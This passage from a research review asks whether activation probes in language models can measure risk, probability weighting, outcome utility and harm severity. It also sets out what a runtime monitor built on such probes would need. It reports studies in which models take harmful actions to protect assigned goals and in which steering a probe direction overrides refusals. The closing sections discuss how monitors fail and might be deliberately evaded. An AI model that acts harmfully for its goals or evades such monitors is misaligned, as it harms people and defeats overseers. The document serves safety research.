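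This vector probably does not isolate an attitude to risk. Anyone who likes money, cautious or not, prefers a 90 per cent chance of $100 to a 10 per cent chance, so the fitted preferences largely reflect how good each gamble is. The researchers could have isolated attitude by using gambles with the same average payout, such as a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The vector also worked best at layer 39 of 42, where it may mainly affect the choice of answer.

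Zhu and colleagues also asked Gemma to rate the risk of 150 real events, such as forging a signature, from 1 to 7. Steering shifted these ratings too, but it worked best at layer 8, a different layer from the best one for the choices. This difference suggests that steering affects the ratings and the choices in different ways. The ratings are closer than the choices to an estimate of risk, but they combine an event's likelihood and severity, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changed.

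### Probability weighting

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted a standard formula for this distortion to the choices of Qwen3-4B:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight in the decision. If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. If α is 0.65 and β is still 1, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.18, and a probability of 0.9 gets 0.79.

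When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it gave outcomes weights close to their stated probabilities, valued money almost linearly, and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. A prompt describing fear made the model reject nearly every gamble. Steering it with a fear vector had a milder effect, making it underweight small and moderate probabilities.

These weights describe choices, which could have several internal causes. Suppose a model treats a 50 per cent chance of $100 as worth $25. It may give the probability a weight of 0.25 and value money linearly, or use the correct weight of 0.5 with the utility function √x, since 0.5 × √100 = √25. We cannot distinguish these explanations just from the sure amounts that the model treats as equal in value to simple gambles like this one. Tak and colleagues report that fear changed both the weights and the utility curve, but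 both changes may reflect the same reluctance to gamble. Without fear, the weights were nearly perfect, perhaps because the model calculated expected values in its written reasoning.

Other studies disagree about how models weight probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that most models had risk preferences and probability weights comparable to those of humans. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a different gambling task, all five of its models distorted probabilities more than humans did but bet closer to the best strategy. The tasks, models and formulas differ, so the parameters probably do not measure a fixed property of language models. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) adds that a model may bid cautiously simply because it has learned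 that sensible answers to such questions are usually small numbers.

### Reading risky behaviour from activations

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let six models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30 per cent. Players lost an average of 10 per cent of each bet, so the best strategy was to stop at once. Llama-3.1-8B lost all its money in 0.4 per cent of games when the bet was fixed at $10, and in 72.3 per cent when it could choose a bet between $5 and $100 each round.

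The researchers then tried to predict this behaviour from the activations of Llama and Gemma-2-9B just before each decision. After removing the effects of the current balance and rounds played, they could still predict measures such as the share of its balance a model would bet. But the best weights for predicting bankruptcy in one game were almost at right angles to those for another, so there was no general readout of risk.

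Steering with the predictive features did not change the bets, but steering with a direction based on the difference between rounds with high and low bets did, more clearly in Gemma. A monitor could use the predictive features to anticipate risky bets, but suppressing them would not prevent such bets. Both results concern what the model is about to do, and neither shows an internal estimate of the chance of losing, because a model could bet its whole balance while representing the odds correctly.

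### Probes for the worth of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how much models value different outcomes. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best predicted the choices:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

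The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent. The difference in utility therefore measures the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes could predict each outcome's utility from its hidden state, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. This is the closest evidence that models combine probability with utility, but it comes from their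 choices, and Mazeika and colleagues did not look for the combination in the activations.

A probe could predict utilities from the description alone, since almost any system that represents text could distinguish pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They let Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices and trained linear probes on the hidden states. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On tasks from a topic left out of training, it was 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes did better than a probe on a model that only converts text into vectors.

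A stronger test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to act as an evil character and compared probe scores for harmful and harmless versions of each task.

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text model | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma came to favour the harmful versions. But the text model's score also moved in that direction, so part of the shift may come from the wording of the prompt.

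The researchers also steered Gemma while it chose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 1 per cent under the strongest push against it to 99 per cent under the strongest push in its favour. Random directions had no effect. This is among the strongest causal results for any magnitude in a language model, but several findings limit it:

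- The same methods did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen.
- For the evil character, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured utilities, which accounts for about 6 per cent of their variation.
- The direction also separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it can override refusals, so it reflects more than a preference between tasks.

### Severity of harm

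Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied choices in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to either cause a harm or give up a goal. They first asked the model to compare the harms with each other and the goals with each other. A single scale of severity, from routine disruption to 100 deaths, matched 98 per cent of its comparisons between harms, and a single scale of importance matched 99 per cent of its comparisons between goals.

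They then measured the margin between the model's score for the harmful option and its score for refusing. The sum of two effects, one for the goal's importance and one for the harm's severity, explained over half of the variation in this margin for combinations they had not used for fitting. Suppose a more important goal raises the margin by 2, whatever the harm. For a mild harm, the margin might go from −1 to 1, which raises the probability of choosing the harmful option from 27 to 73 per cent. For a severe harm, it might go from −5 to −3, which raises the probability only from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent.

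The scales come from the probabilities of answer tokens, so the study does not show where or how the model represents severity. Existing probes for harmful content read hidden states, but they are trained on yes-or-no labels. Their scores therefore reflect how likely a text is to count as harmful, not how severe the harm would be. Instructions for shoplifting could score 0.99 and an ambiguous request about a deadly pathogen only 0.60. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), whose probes detect harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B, acknowledges that practical use may require finer-grained scores.

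### What a monitor would have to establish

A monitor would read one of these quantities while a model runs and raise an alarm when that quantity crosses a threshold. Its developers would first have to show that the monitor measures the intended quantity. For expected loss, they would need to vary the probability, the amount and the wording separately. Gilg and colleagues come closest to this standard because they changed preferences while keeping tasks fixed, but nobody has yet met it for expected loss or severity.

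The threshold must also work on new data. Probes for correctness can lose their calibration on a new task, and probes for harm have a similar problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and that its probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At those rates, if a monitor received 1,000 such prompts and 10 harmful ones, and caught all 10, only about 2 to 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

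A probe used as a monitor should keep working when the model changes. The same paper found that harm probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about equally well in two successor models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But preference probes transferred only partly between characters that Gilg and colleagues created with prompts, and hardly at all between Qwen's default character and a sadistic one created by further training. Developers would therefore have to test a probe again after each round of training.

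A monitor doesn't need causal evidence, since a signal can predict behaviour without causing it. But such a signal may disappear under new conditions while the behaviour continues. Steering a preference direction changes Gemma's choices, which makes a probe along that direction more credible. Deleting a direction is a weaker test, because the same information may remain elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to each other that all track preferences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after the deletion to check whether the information is gone.

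The largest gap is the lack of tests against deliberate evasion. *Safety Beyond the Interface* leaves adversarial attacks on its harm probes to future work, and Xu and colleagues do the same for value units. A suitable test would be to train a model to cause harm while keeping the monitor's score low, then measure how often the monitor still detects the harm.

A low rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary tests would not make up for this gap. Jaipersaud and Creager split that rate into two factors:

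rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A model that chooses harm in 4 per cent of runs might reach a decision in every run, or it might reach one in only 5 per cent of runs and choose harm in 80 per cent of those. In the simulated office tasks, low rates were mostly due to runs that never reached a decision. A more capable model might decide more often, so developers would need to check the monitor on the runs that reach a decision.
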